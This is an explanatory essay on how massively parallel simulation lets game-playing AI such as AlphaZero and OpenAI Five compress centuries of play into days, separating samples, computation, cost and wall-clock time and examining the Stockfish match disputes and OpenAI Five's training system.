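# Massively parallel simulation and the sample inefficiency of game-playing AI

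## What is compressed when centuries of play fit into days?

Massively parallel simulation runs many copies of a game, or of a model of the physical world, at once and trains a single computer program on the experience from all of them. The best-known programs trained this way play games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go, and OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for control of a map. Both practised far longer than any person could. OpenAI wrote in June 2018 that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day.

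Nobody waited 180 years, so something shrank. Saying exactly what takes some knowledge of how such a program learns and what its designers count.

### How the program learns

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. OpenAI's *Part 1*, which opens an introductory course on the method, describes a loop between an agent and an environment. At every step the agent observes all or part of the current situation and takes an action. The environment then changes state and returns a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each situation. In AlphaZero and OpenAI Five, the policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters.

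The environment here is a *simulator*, a program that runs a game or models a piece of the world so that a learner can act in it and see the result. Each *sample*, or step, consists of a situation, the action taken and what followed, and an unbroken run of steps is a rollout. A video game is its own simulator, but a robot's simulator only approximates the world, so a policy that walks well in simulation may stumble on a real floor. Roboticists call this loss of skill the *sim-to-real gap*.

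Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return adds up the rewards along a rollout, usually with later rewards counting a little less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ slightly below 1.

For each action the policy took, the learning algorithm estimates how much better the game went afterwards than it usually does from that situation. It then adjusts the parameters to make actions with better-than-usual results more probable. The algorithm learns only from the score, because the data doesn't label the right moves. The score may arrive thousands of steps after the move that earned it, and the algorithm needs many samples to tell a good move from a lucky one.

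A game for two sides also needs an opponent. In *self-play*, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the learner, which gives it an unlimited supply of opponents of roughly the right strength at every stage. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its current self and 20% against past selves, to guard against what OpenAI called "strategy collapse". It did not train on human games. In the first matches, its heroes (Dota 2's characters) wandered aimlessly around the map. After several days of training, they regularly used basic human strategies.

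Large systems split the work between two groups of machines. *Rollout workers* play the game with the current policy and send back samples. The *optimizer* uses those samples to update the policy's parameters, then publishes the new version for the workers to use. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes this loop for OpenAI Five, whose network had about 159 million parameters. Its *batch size*, the number of samples used in one update, ranged from one to three million steps. Because the workers keep playing while the optimizer computes, a sample may come from a policy that is already out of date. The sample's *staleness* is M − N, where N is the version that produced it and M is the version the optimizer is now improving.

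The copies of the simulator that feed one learner in this way are called its *parallel environments*. The Stanford course lecture *Creating AI Agents + Simulating Virtual Worlds for Training* (2024) describes the common approach, which is to treat an existing game engine as a black box and run many copies of it.

### Samples, computation, money and time

The figure "180 years a day" gives an amount of experience and the time taken to gather it, but not how much computing that took or what the computing cost. People who quote it often confuse these four quantities.

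The first is the number of samples the learner uses. *Sample efficiency* is the skill it gains per unit of experience. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it for a fixed task and score as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach that score. This definition requires a measure of skill. For Atari video games, researchers use the score as a percentage of a human player's. OpenAI used *TrueSkill*, a rating computed from match results, on a scale where an agent that acts at random has 0 and a gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger side wins about 80% of the time.

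Computation is the arithmetic that the machines perform to simulate the steps, choose the actions and update the policy. Money is what that arithmetic costs, which depends on the hardware as well as the amount of computation. (OpenAI ran its Dota games on "preemptible" processor cores, which a cloud company rents out at a discount because it may take them back at any moment.) *Wall-clock time* is the real time that passes during training, however much play the machines simulate.

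A made-up case keeps them apart. Suppose a learner needs a billion steps and one copy of the game, on one processor core, produces 100 steps a second. A single copy would need ten million seconds, about 116 days. A thousand copies on a thousand cores need 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. In both cases the learner consumes a billion samples and the cores work for about 2,800 core-hours, and at one cent per core-hour the bill comes to $28 either way. Only the wait has changed. In symbols, with N copies that each run at v steps a second, and U for the time that the optimizer spends on its updates if it works while the games stand still,

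wall-clock time = S / (N × v) + U,

and N appears in no formula for S, for the computation or for the price.

In the ideal case, which Berner and colleagues call linear speedup, twice the machines reach the same skill in half the time, so the total machine-days and cost stay the same. In practice, the speedup from their larger system was smaller than the increase in hardware, so it used more samples and computation to reach the same skill. Running parallel copies of the game can shorten training, but it does not reduce the samples, computation or money required, and it can increase them.

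The term U matters too. *FlashSAC* (2026), a paper on training simulated robots, splits its running times the same way, into time spent interacting with the environment and time spent on the algorithm's own work. Extra copies affect the first part. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured this directly by holding the batch at 98,304 samples and varying the number of simulated robots that produced it. More robots shortened every part of the cycle except the learning step, which took the same time throughout.

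Atari programs came to train on far more play in far less time. By Dorner's figures, DeepMind's 2015 program DQN trained on 200 million frames per game over 9.5 days, while its 2019 program MuZero trained on 20 billion frames in 12 hours. At the games' 60 frames a second, play rose from about 39 days to more than ten years, while training time fell by a factor of 19. MuZero ran on tens of Google's specialised chips, so the computation did not fall along with the training time. MuZero could also learn far more from each frame than DQN, though DeepMind gave its main version a hundred times as many. A separate version trained on only 200 million frames reached a median score across the games of 731% of the human level, while DQN never reached 100% with the same amount of play.

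Methods that learn more from each sample can take longer to train. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) timed two methods over the same ten million steps. One learns a model of the environment and then practises inside it, a technique known for its sample efficiency. It took considerably longer to reach a given score than the method without a model, because learning the model and practising in it require extra computation. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) timed PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, against two more sample-efficient methods. With 2,048 parallel environments, PPO often reached strong performance in less time. The paper acknowledges that it compared PPO in its usual massively parallel form with the other two methods at their default settings, so the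 result is evidence about common practice more than about the algorithms themselves.

### Sixty-six thousand games at once

OpenAI Five played 180 years of Dota per day, or about 65,700 days of play in one day. If each copy of the game runs at normal speed, that takes about 66,000 copies. OpenAI Five chose an action 7.5 times per second of play, so its *throughput*, the number of simulated steps per second summed over all copies, was about half a million.

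Throughput is the number of copies times their speed, and an engineer can raise either one. If each copy ran at ten times normal speed, 6,600 copies would be enough. At half speed, the same throughput would take about 131,000 copies, but running slower is sometimes the better choice. Berner and colleagues ran their games at about half speed because the machines could then hold slightly more than twice as many.

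Making a simulator faster mostly means reducing what it computes. OpenAI's policy received the state of the game as a list of numbers, so the machines did not have to render images, which OpenAI estimated would have required thousands of graphics chips (GPUs). The simulator still has to run the game's rules. Dota's rules fill hundreds of thousands of lines of code and take milliseconds to run for each tick of the game's internal clock, compared with nanoseconds for a chess or Go engine.

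Running more copies of a simulation raises throughput only if there is more hardware to run them on, or if the existing hardware is partly idle. In the simulator from *ReForge* (2026), a paper on video streaming, extra copies on a single processor core brought no gain because they shared the core. With one copy in each of several parallel processes, throughput grew almost in proportion to the number of processes, up to 16. A GPU is built to do the same operation on thousands of numbers at once, so one small simulation leaves most of it unused. In *CRESSim-Neo* (2026), a simulator for surgical robots that runs on a single GPU, throughput rose strongly with the number of copies, then levelled off at a point that depended on the task.

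Neither route can change the order of events inside one game. The next state depends on the present state and the action just taken, and the policy must see the present state before it can choose that action. A game of n steps therefore takes at least n times the combined time of one simulator step and one policy response, however many machines are used. An average Dota game runs for 45 minutes and 80,000 ticks. At one millisecond per tick, the low end of OpenAI's "milliseconds", running the rules alone would take 80 seconds, and adding more hardware running the same code would not shorten that. So 66,000 copies at normal speed produce 66,000 games in 45 minutes, but each game still takes 45 minutes.

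Separate games can run at the same time because none of them needs another's result. *ReForge* describes a simulator in which the random events in each copy depend only on that copy's label and the place in its own sequence. Fifty copies run side by side on a GPU therefore produce the same episodes as fifty run one after another on an ordinary processor, and only the timing differs.

Parallel copies of a game can run independently while the policy stays the same, but training has to change the policy. Updates must happen in sequence, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced. More copies can fill a larger batch in the same time, which makes each update more reliable, but beyond the *critical batch size* further samples bring rapidly diminishing returns. Long games also limit how often the policy can be updated. A Dota game could occupy a rollout worker for up to two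 hours, so an optimizer that waited for whole games played with the latest parameters could have made only one update every two hours. Berner and colleagues instead had the workers send fragments of 256 steps, each about 34 seconds of play.

### The objection and the reply

People who doubt that such systems learn well point to the first of the four quantities. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) reports that one of the best Atari learners of its day needed about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to match human scores on games that most people pick up within a few minutes. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that language models train on close to a million times as many words as a person meets before adulthood. On this view, a learner that needs so much more practice than a person lacks something important that people have,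 and will struggle wherever practice is slow, expensive or dangerous.

Irpan also states the obvious counterpoint: "what if we just ignore sample efficiency?" When a simulator can easily produce experience, as it can for games, builders care about training time and cost rather than the number of samples. The podcast essay adds that a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of uses, so a model that needs far more experience than a human can still pay for itself.

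## How did AlphaZero pass the strongest engines within hours?

DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, announced AlphaZero in December 2017. The program began with the rules of chess and random play, and after four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 chess engine championship. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the method and gives the supporting figures. A year later the team published a revised account in *Science*, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), which changed several of the numbers.

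### A network that steers a search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position s and computes two things:

(p, v) = f_θ(s).

θ stands for the network's parameters. The list p holds a probability for each possible move, and v is a single number that estimates the result of the game, on a scale where a loss counts −1, a draw 0 and a win +1. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares. They record where the pieces stood in the last eight positions, along with facts that the board alone doesn't show, such as whether a player may still castle. The output covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and AlphaZero sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero.

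Before each move, AlphaZero uses this network to search ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The search builds a tree with the current position at its root and the moves that could follow as its branches. During training, it makes 800 passes through the tree for every move. Each pass starts at the root and follows moves downward until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the resulting v to a running average for every move on the path.

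At each position, the search follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's running average. U is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability the network gave the move and N is the number of passes that have followed it. The search tries a move with a high P early, but U shrinks with each pass through that move, so the search keeps returning to it only if its Q is good.

Stockfish scored positions with a formula that programmers had built from features such as material and king safety, and it examined about 70 million positions a second, compared with about 80,000 for AlphaZero. Its alpha-beta search assumes that each side picks its best move, so one badly misjudged position can determine which move it chooses. AlphaZero averages its evaluations of all the positions it has examined beyond a move, and Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel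 out in the average. They suggest this is why a neural network could now compete, when earlier programs that used one inside an alpha-beta search could not keep up with faster, handcrafted scoring.

### How the search trains the network

The share of the search's 800 passes that went through each move at the root gives a second list of probabilities, π. In self-play, AlphaZero draws the moves for both sides from π. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities at the root, so that it keeps trying moves the network rates poorly. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Each position s from the game can then serve as a training example, together with its search probabilities π and the result z.

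Training adjusts θ to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is small when the network's estimate v is close to the actual result. The second, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last term keeps the parameters from growing large, and the constant c sets the strength of this effect.

To illustrate the second term, suppose a position has three legal moves, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the search makes 400 passes through the first move, 300 through the second and 100 through the third, π is 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. The cross-entropy is then about 1.34, and it would fall to its minimum of about 0.97 if the network's probabilities equalled π. The update therefore raises the probability of the first move and lowers that of the third.

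This works because looking ahead usually improves on a first guess. The search starts from the network's probabilities and corrects some of them by examining what follows. Training carries those corrections back into the network, so the next search starts from a better guess. The search also gives AlphaZero a separate target for every position, so it does not have to learn from the final score alone. Each move takes 800 evaluations, where playing straight from the network would take one, so AlphaZero uses far more computation to learn more from each sample.

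AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier Go program, used much the same loop but tested the new network against the best one so far after each round of training. The new network began generating games only if it won more than 55% of the test games. AlphaZero drops this test. It continually updates a single network and always generates games with the latest parameters. This removes the evaluation matches and the wait for a round to finish, but a bad update can go straight into the next games. That risk probably did little harm, because all the repeat runs in the *Science* paper reached similar strength.

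### Nine hours on 5,000 chips

DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, using tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks. According to the preprint, 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the training games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the network, in 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. The *Science* paper lists 16 training chips instead of 64, but the same nine hours for chess. If both counts are right, the training chips did not limit the speed of training.

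The table lists the figures from the two versions. Elmo was the 2017 computer shogi champion, and AlphaGo Lee is the version of AlphaGo that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The last column is the training time multiplied by 5,000 chips.

| Game | Games played | Full training | Search per move | Opponent passed | Chip time for self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 40 ms | Stockfish, after 4 hours and 300,000 updates | 5.1 TPU-years |
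| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 80 ms | Elmo, after under 2 hours and 110,000 updates | 6.8 TPU-years |
| Go (2017 figures) | 21 million | 34 hours | 200 ms | AlphaGo Lee, after 8 hours and 165,000 updates | 19 TPU-years |
| Go (2018 figures) | 140 million | 13 days | 200 ms | AlphaGo Lee, after 30 hours and 74,000 updates | 178 TPU-years |

AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, or about 1,360 a second. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, which AlphaZero played in a little over two minutes.

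Each chip played about 8,800 games, or one every 3.7 seconds. At 40 milliseconds per move, that is enough time for 92 moves, 46 by each side, which is a plausible length for a chess game. Search therefore accounts for roughly all of the chips' time. A contributor to the forum thread *In chess,AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish after just 4 hours* reached a similar answer from the training batches. If the learner used each position once, every chip had about 56 milliseconds per search, somewhat more than the 40 it needed.

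The network takes up those 40 milliseconds. Eight hundred evaluations in 40 milliseconds is 20,000 a second for each chip, or one every 50 microseconds. This is consistent with AlphaZero's speed in its matches, where it examined 80,000 positions a second on four TPUs. Applying the rules of chess takes far less time, partly because a chessboard has 64 squares and a modern processor handles 64 bits at once (Buchner, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*). A program can store "every square with a piece on it" as a single number, combine such numbers in one clock cycle and look up the legal moves in precomputed tables.

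Stockfish's speed gives a rough upper limit on the time needed to apply the rules of chess. It searched 70 million positions a second on 64 processor threads, or just over a million per thread. Each position therefore took one thread less than a microsecond, including the time spent scoring it and managing the search. AlphaZero's network needed about fifty times as long per position on a whole specialised chip, so even an instantaneous chess simulator would hardly have shortened the training. Playing more games per second required more chips to run the network, and DeepMind had 5,000 of them.

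### More games or more updates

On a mailing list for Go programmers, Hiroshi Yamashita compared the Go figures in the two supplementary tables and asked whether the difference was a typo. That seems unlikely, because Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) also gave 13 days for the full training and 30 hours for passing AlphaGo Lee in *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the *Science* paper.

The 2017 and 2018 versions of the AlphaZero paper both list 700,000 updates, but the number of new Go games per update rose from about 30 to about 200. The chips finished about 170 Go games a second by the 2017 figures and about 125 by the 2018 ones. Most of the additional training time in the later version went into playing more games between updates.

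At those average rates, the 2018 program had played about 15 million games when it passed AlphaGo Lee, and the 2017 program about 5 million. The 2018 program needed fewer than half as many updates because fresh games made each update more useful, but playing three times as many games took almost four times as long. Within limits, a builder can reach a given strength with either more games or more updates, and the 2017 program got there sooner by using fewer games.

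AlphaZero needed more games than its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, whose three-day version learned from 4.9 million games. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, estimated that those games took about eight years of thinking time, so roughly a thousand had to run at once to finish in three days. AlphaGo Zero learned more from each game by turning every position into eight, since a Go position remains valid when rotated or reflected. Chess and shogi lack that symmetry because pawns move only forward, so DeepMind dropped this step to keep one algorithm for all three games.

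By the 2018 figures, AlphaZero played nearly 29 times as many Go games as AlphaGo Zero's three-day version and then won 61% of its games against it. DeepMind gave up sample efficiency for generality and made up the difference with hardware. DeepMind also had a stronger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, but did not use it as the opponent. In Go, AlphaZero passed a program from 2016 within hours and a more recent one after a longer run. Its two strongest opponents in the other games were champions at the time.

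### What "four hours" leaves out

"Four hours" is wall-clock time. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported that José Camacho Collados, an AI researcher and international chess master, complained that this figure hid the amount of computing. He estimated that the training would have taken a single TPU about two years, which is consistent with 5,000 chips working for four hours (2.3 years). The preprint states the number of chips, so his complaint applies more to the headline than to the paper.

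*AlphaZero Chess*, an early news report by Doggers for Chess.com, combined two results when it described AlphaZero as beating Stockfish 64–36 "after just four hours of self-training". The network that won by that score had trained for nine hours. AlphaZero's rating passed Stockfish's after four hours, in games where each side had one second per move.

Neither figure includes the work done before the run. DeepMind reused search settings that it had tuned for AlphaGo Zero by Bayesian optimisation, an automated procedure that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next ones. The team also tried another way of encoding moves in chess and shogi, but it trained slightly more slowly and reached almost the same strength. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for AlphaZero-Like Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this kind of training depends on many such settings, which researchers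 have studied surprisingly little.

The reported hours cover training but not the earlier work of developing the method. Still, the same settings worked for chess, shogi and Go with only minor adjustments, so the chess result is unlikely to have depended on a long search for settings that suited chess.

Outsiders could not check any of this at first, because DeepMind had not released its code and few research groups had the thousands of TPUs needed to repeat the run. The *Science* paper came with pseudocode (a step-by-step outline of the program), and open-source projects later rebuilt the method.

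### Stockfish's complaint and the second match

The loudest objections concerned the match itself. In the preprint's 100 chess games, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Pineta reposted a comment from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, who found the results "not particularly meaningful" because of the settings.

Each program had exactly one minute per move. Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, but that work was useless when the time per move was fixed. The Stockfish version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested.

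Limited memory also handicapped Stockfish. Chess engines store analysed positions in a hash table to avoid analysing them again, and Stockfish's threads also use it to share results. DeepMind gave Stockfish a one-gigabyte table. A contributor to the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong* calculated that at 70 million positions a second and ten bytes each, the search would write about 700 megabytes every second. At that rate, it would overwrite the whole table about forty times during a one-minute move.

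Collados also objected that the hardware was unequal and that all ten published games were AlphaZero wins. The hardware complaint is hard to settle because no single machine suits both programs. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and cannot use a TPU, while AlphaZero would be very slow without one.

The *Science* paper addressed most of these objections with a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so Stockfish could manage its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the 2016 championship, and the Chess Programming Wiki gives its hash table as 32 gigabytes. It also had tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero ran on four first-generation TPUs and simply spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move. It won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839.

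AlphaZero scored 57.5% in the second match, against 64% in the first. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strength, a player who is d points stronger should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average. The first match implies a lead of about 100 points and the second about 52, so AlphaZero's lead was about half as large when Stockfish had better conditions. Some of the drop may come from the longer games, because strong programs draw more often when they have more time, and draws bring the two scores closer.

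In tougher tests, AlphaZero also beat a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong library of opening moves. It won from common human openings and from the starting positions of the 2016 championship. It beat Stockfish even when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time and examined about one ten-thousandth as many positions. This result is the most relevant to the complaint about unequal hardware, because Stockfish would need the equivalent of more than a tenfold time advantage from a fairer machine to draw level. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo.

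AlphaZero's reported speed also dropped between the two papers, from 80,000 positions a second to 60,000, and some readers wondered whether DeepMind had held the program back. A DeepMind employee who worked on the program said in the forum thread *Alphazero news* (2018) that he believed the earlier figure came from the opening position and the later one covered every move of the games.

chess24, a chess news site, asked whether the second match would end the controversy over Stockfish. It settles who was stronger by the end of training, but not when the lead changed hands. The *Science* paper still puts the crossing at four hours and 300,000 updates, and it still measures that point in games at one second per move, the kind of fixed limit that Romstad had criticised. The winner of the 1,000 games was the fully trained network. On conditions that suited Stockfish, then, AlphaZero passed it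 at some point within nine hours, and four hours is the figure for very fast games.

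## How did OpenAI Five play 180 years of Dota 2 a day?

AlphaZero's neural network took up nearly all the computing time during training, because updating a chessboard takes very little computation. Dota 2 takes much more, because the program has to simulate streams of computer-controlled creatures marching between the two teams' bases and heroes who collect gold to buy equipment. OpenAI trained on the original engine from Valve, the game's maker, rather than writing a lighter copy. It ran the engine on as many as 172,800 processor cores at once and kept the neural network on separate machines.

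### The machines

In the system Berner and colleagues describe, the rollout workers run only the game, on CPUs. A separate pool of "forward pass" GPUs runs the policy and chooses the heroes' actions. The optimizer, another pool of GPUs, writes each new version of the parameters to a central store called the controller, and the forward-pass GPUs fetch the latest version.

OpenAI adopted this layout during the project. In its June 2018 announcement, it described each rollout worker as running both a copy of the game and the agent that played it. The network then had only 58 megabytes of parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the final network was about eleven times as large, which is a lot for a processor core to evaluate several times a second. A GPU can evaluate it for dozens of games at once, so many workers can share one. Rerun, a second training run in 2019, used one forward-pass GPU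 for every 100 cores.

| | June 2018 announcement | Main run, 2018–19 | Rerun, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores for games | 128,000 | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| GPUs choosing actions | none listed separately | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| GPUs updating the policy | 256 | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| Steps per update | 1.05 million | 0.98 to 3.15 million | 0.98 million |

The rollout cores, the forward-pass GPUs and the optimizer GPUs each accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. The remaining 10% paid for the controller, the games used to rate the agent and other overhead. Generating the games therefore cost about twice as much as training on them.

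### From 34 seconds of play to a new policy

In a game running on one core, the Dota engine advances 30 ticks for each second of play. Every fourth tick, code that OpenAI loaded into the game uses Valve's interface for bot writers to collect what the team can see. The interface excludes everything in the "fog of war", the parts of the map hidden from the team. The worker turns the collected information into about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of each unit, and sends them over the network to a forward-pass GPU.

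The GPU collects about 60 such requests and processes them together. It runs five copies of the same network for each team, one per hero, and an extra input identifies the hero each copy controls. An LSTM, a kind of network layer that carries a memory from one step to the next, holds 84% of the parameters. Its memory lets the network base a choice on earlier events in the game as well as the current observation.

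The network gives a probability to each main action, such as moving, attacking or casting a spell, and to each choice of which unit to target and which point to aim at on a 9-by-9 grid around that unit. The GPU draws an action from these probabilities and sends it back. In the matches against the world champions, a hero had an average of 8,000 to 80,000 possible combinations per step, depending on the hero.

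The engine runs the next four ticks while the GPU computes an action, then picks up that action at the next step, so neither the CPU core nor the GPU has to wait for the other. The drawback is that every action is based on information that is one step old. In The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman worked out an average reaction time of 2.5 ticks, or about 80 milliseconds, for the June 2018 system. The final system averaged 217 milliseconds, or 6.5 ticks. The four-tick difference is exactly one step, so the overlap probably accounts for all of it. The overlap also brought the agent's reaction time closer to that of people, who typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see.

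Each step also produces a reward. A hero earns 0.006 for every unit of gold and loses 1 for dying. The team earns 5 for winning and between 2.25 and 4.5 for each enemy tower it destroys. The system then subtracts the other team's average reward, so one side can gain only at the other's expense. OpenAI's staff chose these amounts at the start of the project, based on their knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

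After 256 steps, or 34 seconds of play, the worker sends the observations, actions and rewards to an optimizer GPU. The game runs at half speed, so these steps take about 68 seconds.

The training algorithm now has to judge each action in the piece. It uses the network's own estimate, V, of the return still to come from a situation:

Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

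Here rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is the discount on later rewards and λ is a constant that OpenAI set to 0.95. Each δ measures how much better or worse one step turned out than V had predicted. A is the weighted sum of these differences, so it is positive when things went better than expected after the action.

This formula allows OpenAI to cut a long game into short pieces. Each term counts about 5% less than the one before it, so A depends mostly on the next 20 steps or so, and cutting the game into pieces of 256 steps loses little. Events after the end of a piece affect A only through V. If a good decision leads to a tower falling five minutes later, V first rises in the situations just before the fall. Later updates spread the increase back to earlier situations, one piece at a time.

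The algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), then adjusts each action's probability according to A. For each step it tries to increase

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 0.8, 1.2)Aₜ),

where ρₜ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that played it. The clip function keeps ρₜ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action is 20% more likely than it was during play, making it more likely still brings no further gain, which stops a single batch from pulling the policy too far.

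The optimizer GPU divides the piece into 16 strips of 16 steps each and puts them in a buffer that holds up to 4,096 strips. For each update, it draws 120 strips at random, calculates how the parameters should change and averages its result with those of the other optimizer GPUs. With 512 GPUs, one update uses 983,040 steps, or about 36 hours of one team's play.

After every 32 updates, the optimizer GPUs send a new version of the parameters to the controller. Rerun produced 54,000 versions in 42 days, or one every 67 seconds, so the optimizer made an update about every two seconds. The forward-pass GPUs check for new parameters frequently and start using them in the middle of games. An average game takes about 90 minutes at half speed, so roughly 80 successive versions of the policy each play part of it.

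An earlier design sent data to the optimizer GPUs only after a game had finished. By then, the data could be several hours and thousands of updates old, and the changes calculated from it were "often useless or destructive". OpenAI's later experiments showed that even much shorter delays slow learning.

### One game per core, at half speed

At half of real-time speed, playing 180 years a day requires about 131,000 simultaneous games. OpenAI's announcement listed 128,000 cores, so the system ran about one game per core.

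That calculation combines a core count from June 2018 with a half-speed figure from the later paper, which describes the final system. The main run gives a similar result. It averaged 250 years a day, which would take about 182,500 simultaneous games at half speed. It never had more than 172,800 cores, so that again comes to slightly more than one game per core.

Running games at half speed increased the total amount of play only because the machines could then run slightly more than twice as many games at once. For example, if a machine could run 100 games at normal speed or 210 at half speed, halving the speed would raise its output from 100 seconds of play per second to 105.

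Berner and colleagues report this gain without explaining it, but uneven load is a plausible cause. At normal speed, the engine has to finish each tick within 33 milliseconds, so a machine needs spare capacity for busy moments such as a fight among ten heroes. At half speed, the engine has 67 milliseconds, which leaves more time to even out the peaks in load.

Even so, 67 milliseconds of core time per tick is a lot when the game's rules take only "milliseconds" to run. Some of the rest presumably went into reading the game's state, packing the observations and waiting for other machines. OpenAI originally collected the visible state through Valve's scripting language, which was slow, and Valve helped to replace this method with one that gathered everything in a single call.

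The amount of play a system can simulate depends on the size of the game as well as the number of cores. An earlier OpenAI bot, which learned a much simpler one-against-one version of Dota, collected about 300 years of play a day on only 60,000 cores. That is nearly two days of play per core per day, compared with about half a day for the full game.

Some reports give 900 years a day rather than 180 because they count each of the five heroes on a team separately. The Register reported 900 years "for all five bots", and OpenAI's announcement gave both numbers. Counting heroes separately has some justification, since each takes its own actions and receives its own rewards, but the five share one game and see almost the same observations, so their experience is much less varied than that of heroes in five separate games. The 180 figure is the right one for estimating how many games ran at once,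 because it measures the game time the machines simulated.

### What OpenAI left out or wrote by hand

Not drawing the game on a screen saved the most computation. It also gave the agent an advantage, because the agent received all the visible information at every step, while a person has to scroll around the map and click on units to find it. Berner and colleagues don't believe this significantly biased the comparison with human players, but none of the published matches isolates its effect.

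OpenAI Five chose an action only at every fourth tick, which cut the number of network evaluations to a quarter. Brockman compared this to "playing with your eyes closed and opening them every four frames". The resulting limit of 450 actions a minute hardly constrained the agent, which averaged 150 to 170 in June 2018.

OpenAI also simplified the game. Matches used 17 of Dota's 117 heroes, and OpenAI removed the items that let a player control several units at once, because supporting those items would have added technical complexity.

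Simple hand-written rules made several decisions that a human player makes:

- which of a hero's abilities to improve as it gains levels
- which items to buy, and in what order
- which items to keep ready for use and which to hold in reserve
- where to send the courier, a unit that carries purchases from the shop to the heroes

These rules were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions. OpenAI gradually gave it control of more. Each transfer took engineering work and carried a risk, because an agent that is bad at a new action may quickly learn never to use it. After OpenAI let the network decide when to pay gold to revive a dead hero immediately, it was at first worse at this than the script. The agent then adapted its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused the option. OpenAI solved this by allowing the new control in a small share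 of training games and slowly raising that share.

The agent learned without data from human games, except in the item rules. During training, OpenAI randomly varied the shopping lists so that the agent would meet opponents with unusual equipment, and drew the replacement items from those people usually buy for each hero.

The detailed, hand-chosen rewards also supplied a good deal of human knowledge. They saved a lot of experience but were not essential for learning to play reasonably well. In a small experiment, OpenAI trained an agent that received a reward only for winning or losing. It reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, well above the 105 or so of a bot that OpenAI had written by hand, but it needed much more play to get there than an agent with the full set of rewards. In the one-against-one game, training on wins and losses alone was about ten times slower and levelled off at a lower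 rating. Neither experiment tested whether an agent could reach championship level without the detailed rewards.

### Ten months to beat the champions

OpenAI measured the computation used for training in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ neural-network operations per second for one day, or about 10²⁰ operations in total (OpenAI, 2018).

The compute used grew rapidly between versions. OpenAI (2018) reported that the June version, which had beaten amateur teams, used 11 petaflop/s-days, and the August version used 35. In a public match that August, the newer version won two games out of three against a team of mostly former professionals ranked in the top 0.05% of players. Later that month it lost to professional teams at The International, Dota's main annual tournament.

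The main training run lasted from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. It had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of compute by April 13, 2019, when OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, who had won The International in 2018, by two games to none. The games lasted 38 and 21 minutes. GosuGamers' *OpenAI next TI champions* noted that the match used altered rules and a different way of choosing heroes from the usual tournament format.

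OpenAI Five did not learn to choose heroes in training because OpenAI assigned them at random. For the match, a separate program chose heroes using the network's estimate of its chance of winning at the start of a game. With 17 heroes there are only 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, so OpenAI could calculate the estimate for each pair in advance. The program then picked the hero that gave the highest estimate against the opponent's strongest replies. After OG's first pick in the opening game, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1%.

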